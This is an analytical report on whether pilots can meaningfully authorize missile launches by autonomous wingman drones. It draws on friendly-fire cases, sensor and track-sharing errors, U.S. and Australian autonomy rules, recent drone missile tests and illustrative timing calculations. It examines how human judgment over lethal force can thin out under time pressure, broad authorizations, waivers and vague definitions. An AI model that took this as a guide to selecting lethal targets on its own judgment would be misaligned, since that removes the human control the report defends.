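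The two pilots and the radar crew were meant to be separate checks on one another, but the leader may have relied on a confirmation that the wingman never meant to give, and both pilots relied on the radar crew to tell them about friendly aircraft. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the pilots had no need to hurry. The commander of the operation thought they had rushed, partly because of a rivalry with F-16 pilots. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, and he said the delay from consulting superiors would have ruined the F-15 pilots' chances of a shootdown. Afterward, the Air Force began listing Black Hawk flight times in the daily schedule and required every aircraft to confirm by voice, before entering the zone, that its Mode 4 worked. These changes made later checks more reliable by giving crews information they had previously assumed someone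 else had.

### What the pilot doesn't see in a wingman's track

When a wingman detects a contact, its software combines repeated detections into a track, estimates the target's position and speed, and classifies it. A datalink sends the result to the fighter, whose software combines it with tracks from other aircraft. The pilot then sees a symbol, perhaps with a confidence label. An "unknown" symbol may mean that the target failed three interrogations or that the wingman never interrogated it, and the pilot would need to treat those cases very differently.

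A percentage beside a symbol can also mislead the pilot. Suppose the software correctly classifies 95 percent of friends and 95 percent of enemies, and designers put "95 percent" beside each hostile symbol. Among the 100 aircraft in the example, the software would mark 19 enemies and 4 friends as hostile. About 17 percent of those symbols would be wrong, although the label implies only 5 percent. An accurate label would have to account for how many enemies were likely to be in the area, which the wingman may not know.

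The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a similar tradeoff in existing air defense systems that can identify aircraft automatically, including Patriot missile batteries. Automatic identification reduces the crew's workload and works faster when the sky is crowded, but it can lead to friendly fire. A pilot whose wingman classifies its own contacts faces the same tradeoff.

The fighter's software also has to determine whether two reports describe the same aircraft. If it splits one friendly jet into two tracks, it may attach the jet's transponder reply to only one of them, leaving an unidentified symbol beside the friendly one. If it merges two aircraft into one track, it may label an enemy as a friend or a friend as an enemy. Even small errors can cause these mistakes, since at 60 nautical miles an error of one degree in direction shifts a target's reported position about a mile to one side, where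 another aircraft may be flying.

Old data makes this worse, because the target has moved since the report. Software can predict the movement of an aircraft that flies straight, but not of one that has just turned. When two aircraft cross paths, the software may swap their labels. A swap would be especially dangerous when one aircraft tracks the target and another fires, as in the Ghost Bat's 2025 missile shot.

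Shared tracks can also make a single mistake look like agreement. If a wingman wrongly classifies a friendly jet as hostile, the symbol may appear on the fighter's display, on a second fighter's display and at a console in an E-7A. A pilot who asks the E-7A for confirmation may hear "hostile" from someone who is looking at the same report from the wingman. If the target has also failed an interrogation and the pilot counts the two fighters' displays as independent tests, the pilot would put the chance that it is friendly at about 1 in 1,800, when the actual chance is still about 1 in 100.

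Designers could reduce this danger by having the system send the evidence along with the label. For each track, the pilot should be able to see which aircraft made the observation, by what method and how long ago. Showing these details for 20 contacts would clutter the screen, but they could appear when the pilot selects a target for attack. A wingman's report and an E-7A's copy of it should count as one source.

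### The Gettysburg and the F-15s over Kuwait

Shared tracks and transponder data both failed in a more recent shootdown. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F jets over the Red Sea and hit one. The jet's crew ejected and survived. The ship's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

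The Navy's investigators found that Link 16, the shared radio network, had dropped out many times before the shot. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that interviews with the ship's crew also revealed several faults with transponder data. Some displays showed old replies or lacked Mode 5, and replies did not always match up with the tracks in a network that combines sensor data from several ships and aircraft. A jet could therefore answer correctly and still not appear as friendly on the ship's display. Air Force Times (2025) adds that these problems had lasted for weeks and that the strike group had done almost nothing about the transponder faults.

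Besides equipment, U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge a decision strongly enough. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. The ship had a full team to question the target's identity, but a fighter pilot directing a wingman may be alone in the cockpit.

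On March 2, 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es by mistake during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East. Unnamed sources said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their F-5s had caused the confusion by entering Kuwaiti airspace (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026), but they had an obvious reason to claim credit. If a Kuwaiti fighter did fire the missiles, recognizing the aircraft as F-15s should have been enough to prevent the mistake, since Iran flies none.

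### Finding a target without identifying it

The X-62A's Have Heat tests of April 2026, which included 27 AI-controlled intercepts, are the best public evidence that software can find and follow an aircraft using a sensor on its own aircraft. The X-62A, a modified F-16, carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which detects heat and sends out no signal that could warn the target. An AI agent used live data from the pod to steer toward a T-38 jet trainer, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. In the X-62A's well-known mock dogfight against an F-16, the two aircraft had exchanged data throughout, but the AI did not have that help in the new tests.

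They still didn't test combat identification. The testers had chosen the T-38 as the target, and *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler's account for the Air Force, describes no step in which the software decided whether the T-38 was friendly. Heat alone wouldn't distinguish friend from enemy, because both sides' engines are hot. A photograph published by DefenseScoop (2026) shows a crew of two setting out on April 16, so the aircraft also had people aboard on at least one mission.

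TWZ considers passive infrared sensors a top priority for CCAs because they can find stealthy aircraft and are immune to radio jamming. But a wingman can't interrogate its target without transmitting, which may reveal the wingman. The pilot could ask another aircraft to interrogate the contact from a safer position, but would have to be sure that the reply came from the aircraft the wingman was tracking. The Air Force plans to add a radar to the X-62A, which would help measure distance and reduce that uncertainty, although its transmissions could also reveal the aircraft.

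A wingman could improve identification by taking a closer look. In 1994 the lead F-15 pilot stayed high for as long as possible because he feared ground fire, other aircraft and hitting the ground. A pilot could expose an uncrewed jet to more of that risk and study the pictures it sent back from different angles for longer than four seconds. Whoever looked at them would still need the right training. Both F-15 pilots said they had not recognized the difference between a Black Hawk's external fuel tanks and a Hind's weapons.

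## What do the rules require of the person who authorizes a wingman's weapon?

American policy requires a person who authorizes a wingman's weapon to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. It doesn't specify how much that person must know about the target or how much time they must have to think. Most of its detail concerns the people who design, test and approve the weapon, and the approval a weapon needs depends largely on whether the pilot or the software chooses the target. Australia has published less about autonomy specifically, and relies on legal reviews of new weapons and on safeguards throughout its armed forces.

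### How much judgment is appropriate?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to designers, so an interface that lets a pilot examine a target and refuse the shot could satisfy it, even if a hurried pilot approves the target without looking.

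The people who authorize a weapon, direct its use or operate it must use appropriate care. These may be different people. For example, an E-7A operator might authorize a shot by a wingman that an F-22 pilot is directing. The wording contains no exception for either of them when the other has checked the target.

The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision again left "appropriate levels" unexplained. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment. Tan lists other factors, including the weapon's function, the time available and how the weapon might fail. A pilot may need only a moment to decide about a contact tracked continuously since it fired on a friendly aircraft, but would need much longer for a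 silent contact near an airline route.

A flexible standard can cover both cases, but a pilot can't use it to determine before takeoff whether a four-second look at a symbol is enough. Pilots have to get that answer from the rules of engagement, tactics and training. The military services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, so a squadron has to teach some working version of the standard even though the Pentagon hasn't written one.

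The directive is more specific about the screen, which must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and give trained operators a clear way to turn functions on and off. A button marked "engage" that approved one missile in one mode and started a five-minute search for targets in another would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The relevant personnel must also be able to explain and audit the technology. Jensen's account of engineers searching through code to find out why a wingman acted as it did suggests that doing so still takes too much work.

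### Who selects the target?

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon is still autonomous if the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but it is then called "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

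A wingman that fires at a target the pilot named is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it flies itself into range and chooses when to fire. The definition lets software find, track and identify potential targets, suggest them to the operator and decide the timing, as long as the operator controls which ones to attack. It also covers homing missiles such as the AIM-120, if crews use tactics that make it likely only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on.

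If the pilot instead permits the wingman to fire at any hostile aircraft in a box of airspace for five minutes, the wingman becomes an autonomous weapon system, because the software decides which aircraft fits that description. Narrowing the description to one model of enemy fighter makes a mistake less likely, but the wingman is still an autonomous weapon system because a type of aircraft is not a specific group of targets.

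The table applies the definitions to five possible orders. The last column concerns the approval by senior officials that autonomous weapons normally need.

| Pilot's order | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Fire at this contact" | Semi-autonomous | No |
| "Yes" to a target that the wingman suggests | Semi-autonomous | No |
| "Fire at these four aircraft flying together" | Semi-autonomous while the group remains identifiable | No |
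| "Fire at any hostile aircraft in this box", with the power to cancel | Operator-supervised autonomous | Normally yes |
| The same order, without the power to cancel | Autonomous | Yes |

The weakness in the second row is that a pilot who approves a suggestion has formally selected the target, whether he or she studied the evidence for a minute or pressed the button by reflex. In the fourth row, the power to cancel is useful only before launch. If the wingman fires two seconds after choosing a target, a pilot in a hard turn can do very little to supervise the attack.

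Authorizing an attack on a group is difficult because the group can break up. Tan imagines a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks, or how the commander who approved the original attack would answer for an unlawful one. Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks. If four fighters split up and the wingman keeps an unbroken track on only two, the pilot's selection still clearly covers those two. To attack the others, the software would have to decide whether a new contact was one of the original four, which comes close to selecting a target itself.

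The category also depends on intended use, so a wingman whose software could choose its own targets can still count as semi-autonomous if the Air Force intends to use it only against targets that people have chosen. This is reasonable up to a point, because almost any weapon can be misused. But two identical aircraft could then fall into different categories because of a single setting or a line in their orders.

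### Senior review and the ways around it

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. According to the legal website Lawfare, the mistaken belief that it does is widespread, including inside the Pentagon. A former official whose office rewrote the policy makes the same point in War on the Rocks, adding that some outside campaigners seemed to believe the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. At the first review, the officials check that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything that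 isn't a target. At the second, they check that the interface, training and tactics have been shown to allow human judgment.

Semi-autonomous weapons and some autonomous ones are exempt from these reviews. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that choose their own targets, if they attack equipment in local defense of a crewed aircraft, ship or base against a sudden or massed attack. A similar exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles on operations. These exemptions could apply to a wingman that shoots down missiles heading for a tanker or for itself.

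It is less clear whether the exemptions would let a wingman fire at the enemy fighter that launched those missiles. Both are for attacks on "materiel", a term the Pentagon defines in a separate dictionary, and the directive doesn't address an aircraft with a person aboard. It is also doubtful that firing at a fighter 40 miles away counts as local defense. An Air Force that wanted wingmen to guard a patrol area this way would run much less risk of breaking the directive if it sought approval first.

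The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that if no weapon had gone through the review, either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The review may therefore be a strong safeguard on paper that officials have little practice in applying.

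Turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one normally requires a new review, as does a large change to the algorithms or targets of an already approved autonomous weapon. A software update that allowed CCAs to choose among hostile aircraft could be ready overnight and look minor to a pilot, but it would need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update due by September 3, also requires an annual review of the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 wording is still the best public guide. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, and it doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. A wingman that picked its own targets while a pilot watched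 could arguably meet that definition. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive around that definition, the pilot might have less to decide before a shot.

### The Air Force's promise of July 2026

When it announced the YFQ-44A's missile test, the U.S. Air Force said that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". There are several ways to reconcile this with White's remark that the aircraft can run the firing sequence on their own within "pilot-defined parameters", although the two seem contradictory.

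The narrowest is that the sequence begins after the pilot has named a target and authorized the shot. The wingman then flies into position, releases the missile and supports it, within limits such as a latest time to fire. The pilot still decides which aircraft to attack but no longer chooses the exact moment of launch, which could matter if new information arrives between authorization and launch.

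White might also have meant that the wingman would find a target, choose a missile, fly into range and then send the pilot a request for consent to release it. The pilot would make the final decision, perhaps with only seconds to examine a shot the software had already prepared. This reading fits White's words less well, because releasing a missile is an essential part of employing it.

On a much broader reading, the parameters are limits the pilot sets in a broad authorization, and software identifies each aircraft. The directive would classify such a wingman as an autonomous weapon, so the two statements are consistent only if the Air Force is using "autonomously" more loosely than the Pentagon does.

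Another possibility is that White was describing what the aircraft can do, while the promise was about what the Air Force will allow. Both statements could then be true, but the pilot's role would depend on a policy that the Air Force could change without building a new aircraft.

The narrow readings have more support. In its July press release, the Air Force calls CCAs "semi-autonomous systems", which under the directive means that people select the targets. A month earlier, a Pentagon official had said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. But "semi-autonomous" may have described how the aircraft flies, since the term comes from a press release and not a technical specification.

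Bloomberg found that a revision of the Pentagon's targeting manual, approved in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The manual says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The Air Force's promise is best read as a description of current policy, which may change during the life of the aircraft.

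### Australia's layers of control

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires Australia and the other countries that have joined it to determine whether international law would forbid the use of any new weapon in some or all circumstances. The Australian Government told the United Nations in 2025 that it reviews new weapons, including those that use AI, during study, development, acquisition or adoption. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

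A legal review examines a weapon and its expected use, not each shot. Reviewers might, for example, accept a Ghost Bat that fires at targets a person has named but forbid it to choose among unidentified aircraft near civilian routes. The person authorizing a shot would have to follow that restriction and still decide whether the particular target was lawful.

Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence*, write that these reviews are meant to keep weapons "within acceptable systems of control". In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Australia explained that human control comes from a series of measures, from design and testing through training, rules of engagement and targeting orders to an evaluation after the weapon's use. A pilot can't discover a software fault in the middle of a fight, so someone has to look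 for it earlier. The weakness of this approach is that people at each stage may assume that someone at another stage has dealt with a problem, much as the F-15 pilots and the radar crew did over Iraq in 1994.

Software that learns or changes often is difficult to review. In April 2024, the Australian military's legal directorate brought experts from eight countries to Sydney to discuss reviews of autonomous weapons, according to a report quoted in *Weapons* (2024) on the law blog barnoldlaw.

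The campaign group SafeGround argues in *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that Australian policy lacks both clear limits on autonomy and a requirement for meaningful human control. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* examines whether national policy should expressly require such control. Australia does not appear to have published a rule specific to the MQ-28 on who may authorize its weapons or what that person must know first.

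### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the principle that people must understand and influence an attack enough for the decision to be theirs. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on would not have that control. Article 36, a British organization named after the treaty provision, brought the phrase into the international debate in 2013, and many groups that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have adopted it.

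The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" partly because of the flexibility its diplomats defended in 2016. The choice between "judgment" and "control" also matters. A pilot who fires an AIM-120 has exercised judgment but soon has no control over the missile. If control meant the power to intervene until impact, it would rule out weapons that air forces have used for decades. Most supporters of the phrase don't ask for that much. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes asked for reliable technology, accurate information, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability. For a pilot authorizing a wingman's shot, these ideas suggest four conditions:

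- The pilot knows what the target is, why the system considers it hostile, what else is nearby and how the weapon is likely to behave.
- The pilot has enough time to weigh that information before the missile leaves the aircraft.
- The pilot can refuse the shot without having to overcome the software, and can cancel an authorization until launch.
- Investigators can establish afterward who authorized the shot and what that person knew, and the person had enough real influence to answer for it fairly.

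A narrow authorization makes the first condition easier to meet because the pilot has to know about only one target. With a broad authorization, the pilot would need confidence in how the software will treat every aircraft that might enter the area. The last condition can't rest on the pilot alone. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reproduces an Australian principle that the people responsible for each phase of an AI system's life should be identifiable and accountable. If a programmer's error makes a friendly jet look hostile, a pilot who checked everything on the screen should not take all the blame.

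Critics often say that "meaningful" is too vague to test. The Strategist's *Should Australia be LAWSless* notes that its practical meaning is unclear, and Tan considers it as ambiguous as the American wording. Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist quoted in Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban*, raises the more practical concern that keeping a person in the loop requires a reliable communications link. The United Nations hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but countries still disagree about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which has slowed work on international rules.

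The vagueness is not a good reason to prefer "appropriate", which is also vague. Broad legal standards, such as reasonable care, often become more precise as people apply them to cases. Testers could also check the four conditions in a simulator by showing pilots a mixture of friendly and enemy tracks and recording how often they refused to authorize attacks on the friendly ones, how long they took and whether their cancellations arrived before launch. An air force would still have to decide how many mistakes were acceptable and how many seconds were enough. It could set those limits under either phrase, and pilots would learn much more from them than from the choice of adjective.

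## Who gave the order in the missile firings so far?

No public account describes a fighter pilot authorizing a missile launch by an autonomous wingman. The Ghost Bat, the Fury and the Vengeance have each fired an AIM-120 in an announced test, though only the Ghost Bat's was fired at a real aircraft. Someone aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorized the Ghost Bat's shot. The person who authorized the Fury's was probably on the ground, and published accounts of the Vengeance's shot don't identify who authorized it.

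| | Ghost Bat, December 2025 | Fury, July 2026 | Vengeance, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the aircraft | An E-7A operator | An operator, probably on the ground | Not identified |
| What found the target | An F/A-18F | No search reported; the software received a track | Not stated |
| Who identified it | The F/A-18F, presumably its crew | No identification reported | No identification reported |
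| Who authorized the shot | Someone aboard the E-7A | An operator, probably on the ground | Not identified |
| What the software did | Moved the aircraft into position and carried out the launch | Took in the track, flew the aircraft and carried out the order | Not itemized |
| What the missile hit | A jet-powered target drone | Nothing, because the target was digital | Nothing, because the target was digital |

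### A fighter's track and a radar aircraft's permission

On December 8, 2025, the Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F took off from separate locations for a test over the Woomera range. According to Boeing (2025), an operator aboard the E-7A then took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, which meant responsibility for its safety and for overseeing the engagement. The F/A-18F flew in formation with the drone and provided sensor coverage. Once the fighter had identified and tracked the target, all three aircraft shared the targeting data. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, received authorization from the E-7A and fired. Its missile destroyed the target, an Australian-made jet drone called the Phoenix.

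The fighter crew therefore did much of the work before the launch, including supplying the track. Someone in a larger aircraft, farther from the target and with no fighter to fly, authorized the shot. The firing is good evidence that a wingman can fire on another aircraft's track, but weak evidence about how well a pilot can find the target, direct the wingman and decide whether to shoot.

Boeing's account leaves out some details that would matter in combat. Boeing doesn't say whether the E-7A operator checked the target with the E-7A's own radar or relied on the fighter's track. In the second case, the operator gave permission without independent evidence. Boeing also doesn't say who told the Ghost Bat to move, or whether the person who controlled the aircraft also authorized the shot.

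Official Australian descriptions differ on whose wingman the drone was. The Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) names both the E-7A and the F/A-18F, while an article published three days later names only the E-7A (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). Both descriptions are reasonable, because the Ghost Bat flew beside the F/A-18F and took orders from the E-7A, but the first could easily lead readers to think the fighter crew was in command.

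Boeing calls the Ghost Bat's missile firing an "autonomous weapon engagement". The aircraft acted autonomously in flying, moving into a firing position and launching the missile once it had permission, but not in finding the target, identifying it or deciding to attack. The engagement was semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* also describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous.

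The drone needed only four human commands, according to FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. At the median of nine seconds per command in Dudek's simulator trials, four would take about 36 seconds, though the commands at Woomera may have been simpler. That count leaves out the fighter's search, the E-7A's oversight and any conversation between the crews. A single pilot would have to do that work as well.

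The Phoenix gave the sensors and the missile a real aircraft to follow, but identifying it was probably much easier than identifying an enemy. The crews already knew their target was a Phoenix. Checking that the track was the Phoenix and not another aircraft in the trial was a serious safety step, but they did not have to work out whether an unknown aircraft was hostile.

### An operator and a track over the Mojave

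The launch photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* has an ID number beginning 260710, which suggests that the Fury fired on July 10, 2026, five days before the announcement. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, described the sequence in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril's Lattice software "ingested a target track", an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and it fired.

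The track described an aircraft that did not exist, so the Fury could not have found it with an ordinary radar or heat sensor. But New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) credits the Fury with most of the work of locating and acquiring the target. Anduril's version is more believable, because the company supplied both the aircraft and the software and would have had good reason to advertise any search the Fury made.

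The operator's location also comes from New Atlas, which cites the U.S. Air Force in reporting that a supervisor on the ground gave the command to fire. The Air Force's release did not give a location. The mistake about the search is a reason for caution, but other evidence also suggests that the operator was on the ground. No account of the test mentions a crewed aircraft taking part, and the first announced control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22 came three months later.

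Shushnar's description of a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike may be another clue. The line of sight between two aircraft at high altitude extends much farther than an AIM-120 can fly, so he probably wasn't describing the path between the Fury and its target. He may have meant "beyond visual range". Or he may have been describing the command link, which would mean that a satellite or another aircraft relayed the order from an operator over the horizon. That would be a change from 2024, when Kendall wanted a direct link to any armed CCA.

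Reports differ on whether the missile was live. An Air Force spokesperson called it inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) says it was probably live, because the photograph shows a yellow band, denoting an explosive warhead, and a brown band, denoting fuel. The spokesperson is probably the better source, since The Aviationist also found the picture too poor to identify the missile's exact variant. Some of the disagreement may be over wording, because a missile with a working motor but no warhead can be called inert even though launching it is a live firing.

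If Wilsbach's account is right, the missile had working guidance. He told Breaking Defense that it had left the aircraft and "was tracking the target", but he gave no further details. The target was simulated, so the radar in the missile's nose would have had nothing to detect. Most likely, the Fury sent the missile course corrections toward the simulated aircraft's position, as it would for a real one.

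### The Vengeance and its weapons bay

The Vengeance fired in November over the Navy's China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reports that it fired a live missile at a digital target. Launching from a bay is a harder mechanical test than launching from under a wing, because the aircraft has to open its doors and get the missile clear of the airframe, but it didn't change how much the operator had to know about the target.

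In a passage quoted by Rogoway, the Air Force release describes the aircraft carrying out "operator commands" precisely, but this refers to earlier flights in which the Vengeance carried inert missiles without launching them. The passage doesn't establish who commanded the November shot or whether that person was in the air. David Alexander of General Atomics called the launch a "complex weapons shot" in Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, but the benefits he then listed all concerned the bay. Under the Air Force's promise of human release, someone must have authorized the launch, but the promise doesn't show how much that person knew or what else they were doing.

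### The missing cockpit

The F-22 flight of October 2026 is the closest a fighter pilot is publicly known to have come to authorizing a shot by a CCA, though a secret test could have gone further. The Air Force has not disclosed the flight's simulated combat tasks, according to Airforce Technology, so it is unclear whether the pilot authorized even a simulated launch. The simulated engagement in the February test with an MQ-20 involved no missile either.

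The first time a new aircraft fires a missile, testers want the person giving the order to watch only that aircraft, which is a good reason to begin with someone outside a fighter. But this means the firings so far have tested the launch under the easiest conditions for that person.

The Ghost Bat's bomb test in California was also authorized from a ground control station. According to New Atlas, the aircraft navigated to the target area by itself and chose an approach that avoided air defenses. Boeing did not disclose whether the bomb hit, according to UA.News. An operator can study a stationary ground target before takeoff, whereas a pilot may have only minutes to deal with an enemy fighter.

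Turkey's Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet built by Baykar, fired a missile before any of these aircraft did. FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight* reports that it shot down an aerial target on November 28, 2025, with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) places the test in December and adds that the jet launched two missiles, one of them at a physical target. Like the Woomera shot, this test is better evidence about hitting an aircraft than the American firings are. Neither article identifies who authorized the firing.

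### What a digital target can test

A digital target works well for testing the steps from order to launch. Engineers can check whether the aircraft receives the track, accepts the operator's command, flies to a suitable firing position and releases the missile safely. They can also compare the missile's path with their models' predictions. They can place the target wherever they like and repeat the same encounter exactly, which is difficult with a real aircraft.

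A test against a digital target can't show whether the wingman would have found a real one. A real aircraft may be hard to see against the ground, turn away from the radar or fly close to another aircraft, and the wingman may lose track of it. Testers can imitate some of these problems by adding errors to the data, but the results will only be as realistic as the errors they choose. A digital target also doesn't reflect the missile's own radar signal or show whether the warhead would explode at the right moment.

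When an F-15EX first fired a missile, in January 2022, the test began with a search for a real aircraft, while the Fury's test, as Anduril described it, began when a track arrived. The crewed F-15EX found a BQM-167 target drone with its own sensors, tracked it and fired, according to Defense News' *Eagle II gets its claws* (2022). The Air Force followed the missile, judged the test a success and ended the missile's flight early. A test manager called this an "end-to-end" verification of the weapons system, and Shushnar used the same term for the Fury's launch.

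A digital test includes identification only if the testers build it in, because a simulated aircraft has no transponder, engine blades or radar signal of its own. If the testers label a track "hostile", the operator has nothing to identify. They could instead make the operator weigh evidence such as a failed interrogation, an uncertain aircraft type and a flight path near an airline route. Nothing published about the Fury or the Vengeance suggests that they did.

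A real target isn't necessarily a better test of judgment. The people at Woomera knew they were there to destroy a drone, so the right answer was to authorize the shot unless the range became unsafe or the equipment failed. A test of judgment has to include some targets that the operator should refuse, and the operator must not know in advance which they are.

Digital targets could be very useful for this because such a test needs many repetitions. If an operator refuses to fire at every one of *n* friendly tracks, and the trials are independent, the highest error rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is:

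Maximum error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an operator made no mistakes on 30 friendly tracks, the true error rate could still be almost 10 percent. Bringing that limit down to 1 percent would take about 300 tracks without a mistake. An air force could not safely run that test with live missiles and crewed jets, but it could simulate 300 encounters. The operator would know that a mistake in simulation could not kill anyone, and might approve a doubtful shot more readily than in combat, or study it for longer than a real fight would allow. The published accounts of the three AIM-120 firings do not mention any friendly track that the operator had to reject as a target.

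## Can a pilot in combat meaningfully authorize a wingman's shot?

A pilot can probably make a meaningful decision about one target that a wingman proposes early in an engagement. If four requests arrive at once, the pilot may have only a few seconds for each, which is too little to examine an unfamiliar contact. But more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In 2003 an American missile crew had about a minute to decide on one track and shot down a British jet.

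### Seven seconds per request

Of the four conditions for meaningful control, time is the easiest to quantify. Suppose two sides close at 600 meters per second, roughly the combined speed of two jets flying toward each other, each at Mach 1. The wingmen detect the opponents at 80 kilometers, and a missile launch is useful only until the distance falls to 40 kilometers. That leaves 67 seconds. If the pilot can spend 40 percent of that time on the wingmen, they get 27 seconds, or just under 7 seconds per request if four wingmen make one request each.

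Time per request = share of attention × (detection range − last launch range) / (closing speed × number of requests)

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption changed | Time until last useful launch | Pilot's time for the wingmen | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 s | 27 s | 6.7 s |
| One wingman | 67 s | 27 s | 27 s |
| Eight wingmen | 67 s | 27 s | 3.3 s |
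| Detection at 120 km | 133 s | 53 s | 13 s |
| Detection at 60 km | 33 s | 13 s | 3.3 s |
| Wingmen need 20 s to classify the targets before asking | 47 s | 19 s | 4.7 s |
| Pilot under attack, with 10 percent of attention to spare | 67 s | 6.7 s | 1.7 s |

Past proposals range from three to eight wingmen per fighter, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning in Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

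The pilot would rarely get the 7 seconds uninterrupted. At 40 percent attention, 7 seconds of thought takes about 17 seconds, during which the opponents come 10 kilometers closer. A pilot who takes the requests in order finishes the first when the opponents are 70 kilometers away and the fourth when they are 40 kilometers away, with no time left. If the first wingman holds its missile until 40 kilometers, it fires on permission the pilot gave 50 seconds earlier.

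A single order covering all four targets gives the pilot little extra time to examine them unless the same evidence applies to all four. If each answer takes a second to enter, four separate answers leave 5.7 seconds to examine each target, while a single answer leaves 6.4. If sensors have followed four aircraft in formation since they left an enemy airfield, the pilot can identify them as a group and spend most of the 27 seconds on that one judgment. If the four contacts come from different directions, the pilot still has to judge each one separately, even when one order covers them all.

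Whether 7 seconds is enough depends on how much the pilot already knows. It may be plenty for a contact the pilot has been watching for two minutes, but it looks very short for a new one. The fighter pilots in Dudek's study took about 7 seconds to check an attack setting that software had proposed, even though they didn't have to fly or defend an aircraft.

Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, told a conference on December 1, 2026, that lethal choices should be "largely intuitive" for the person in the heat of battle, Trevithick reports. A clearer display would save seconds that the pilot now spends reading and sorting information. But if the design makes approval feel like the natural answer, the pilot may use those seconds to move on to the next request instead of checking the evidence for this one.

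### Three ways to say yes

The pilot can authorize a shot ahead of time. The table compares approving each shot when the wingman is ready to fire, approving a named target in advance, and approving a class of targets within a set area and time period.

| | Each shot | Named target in advance | Class of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pilot knows when deciding | The latest evidence about that target, if there is time to read it | The evidence at the time of approval | The limits and the expected traffic, but nothing about the individual aircraft |
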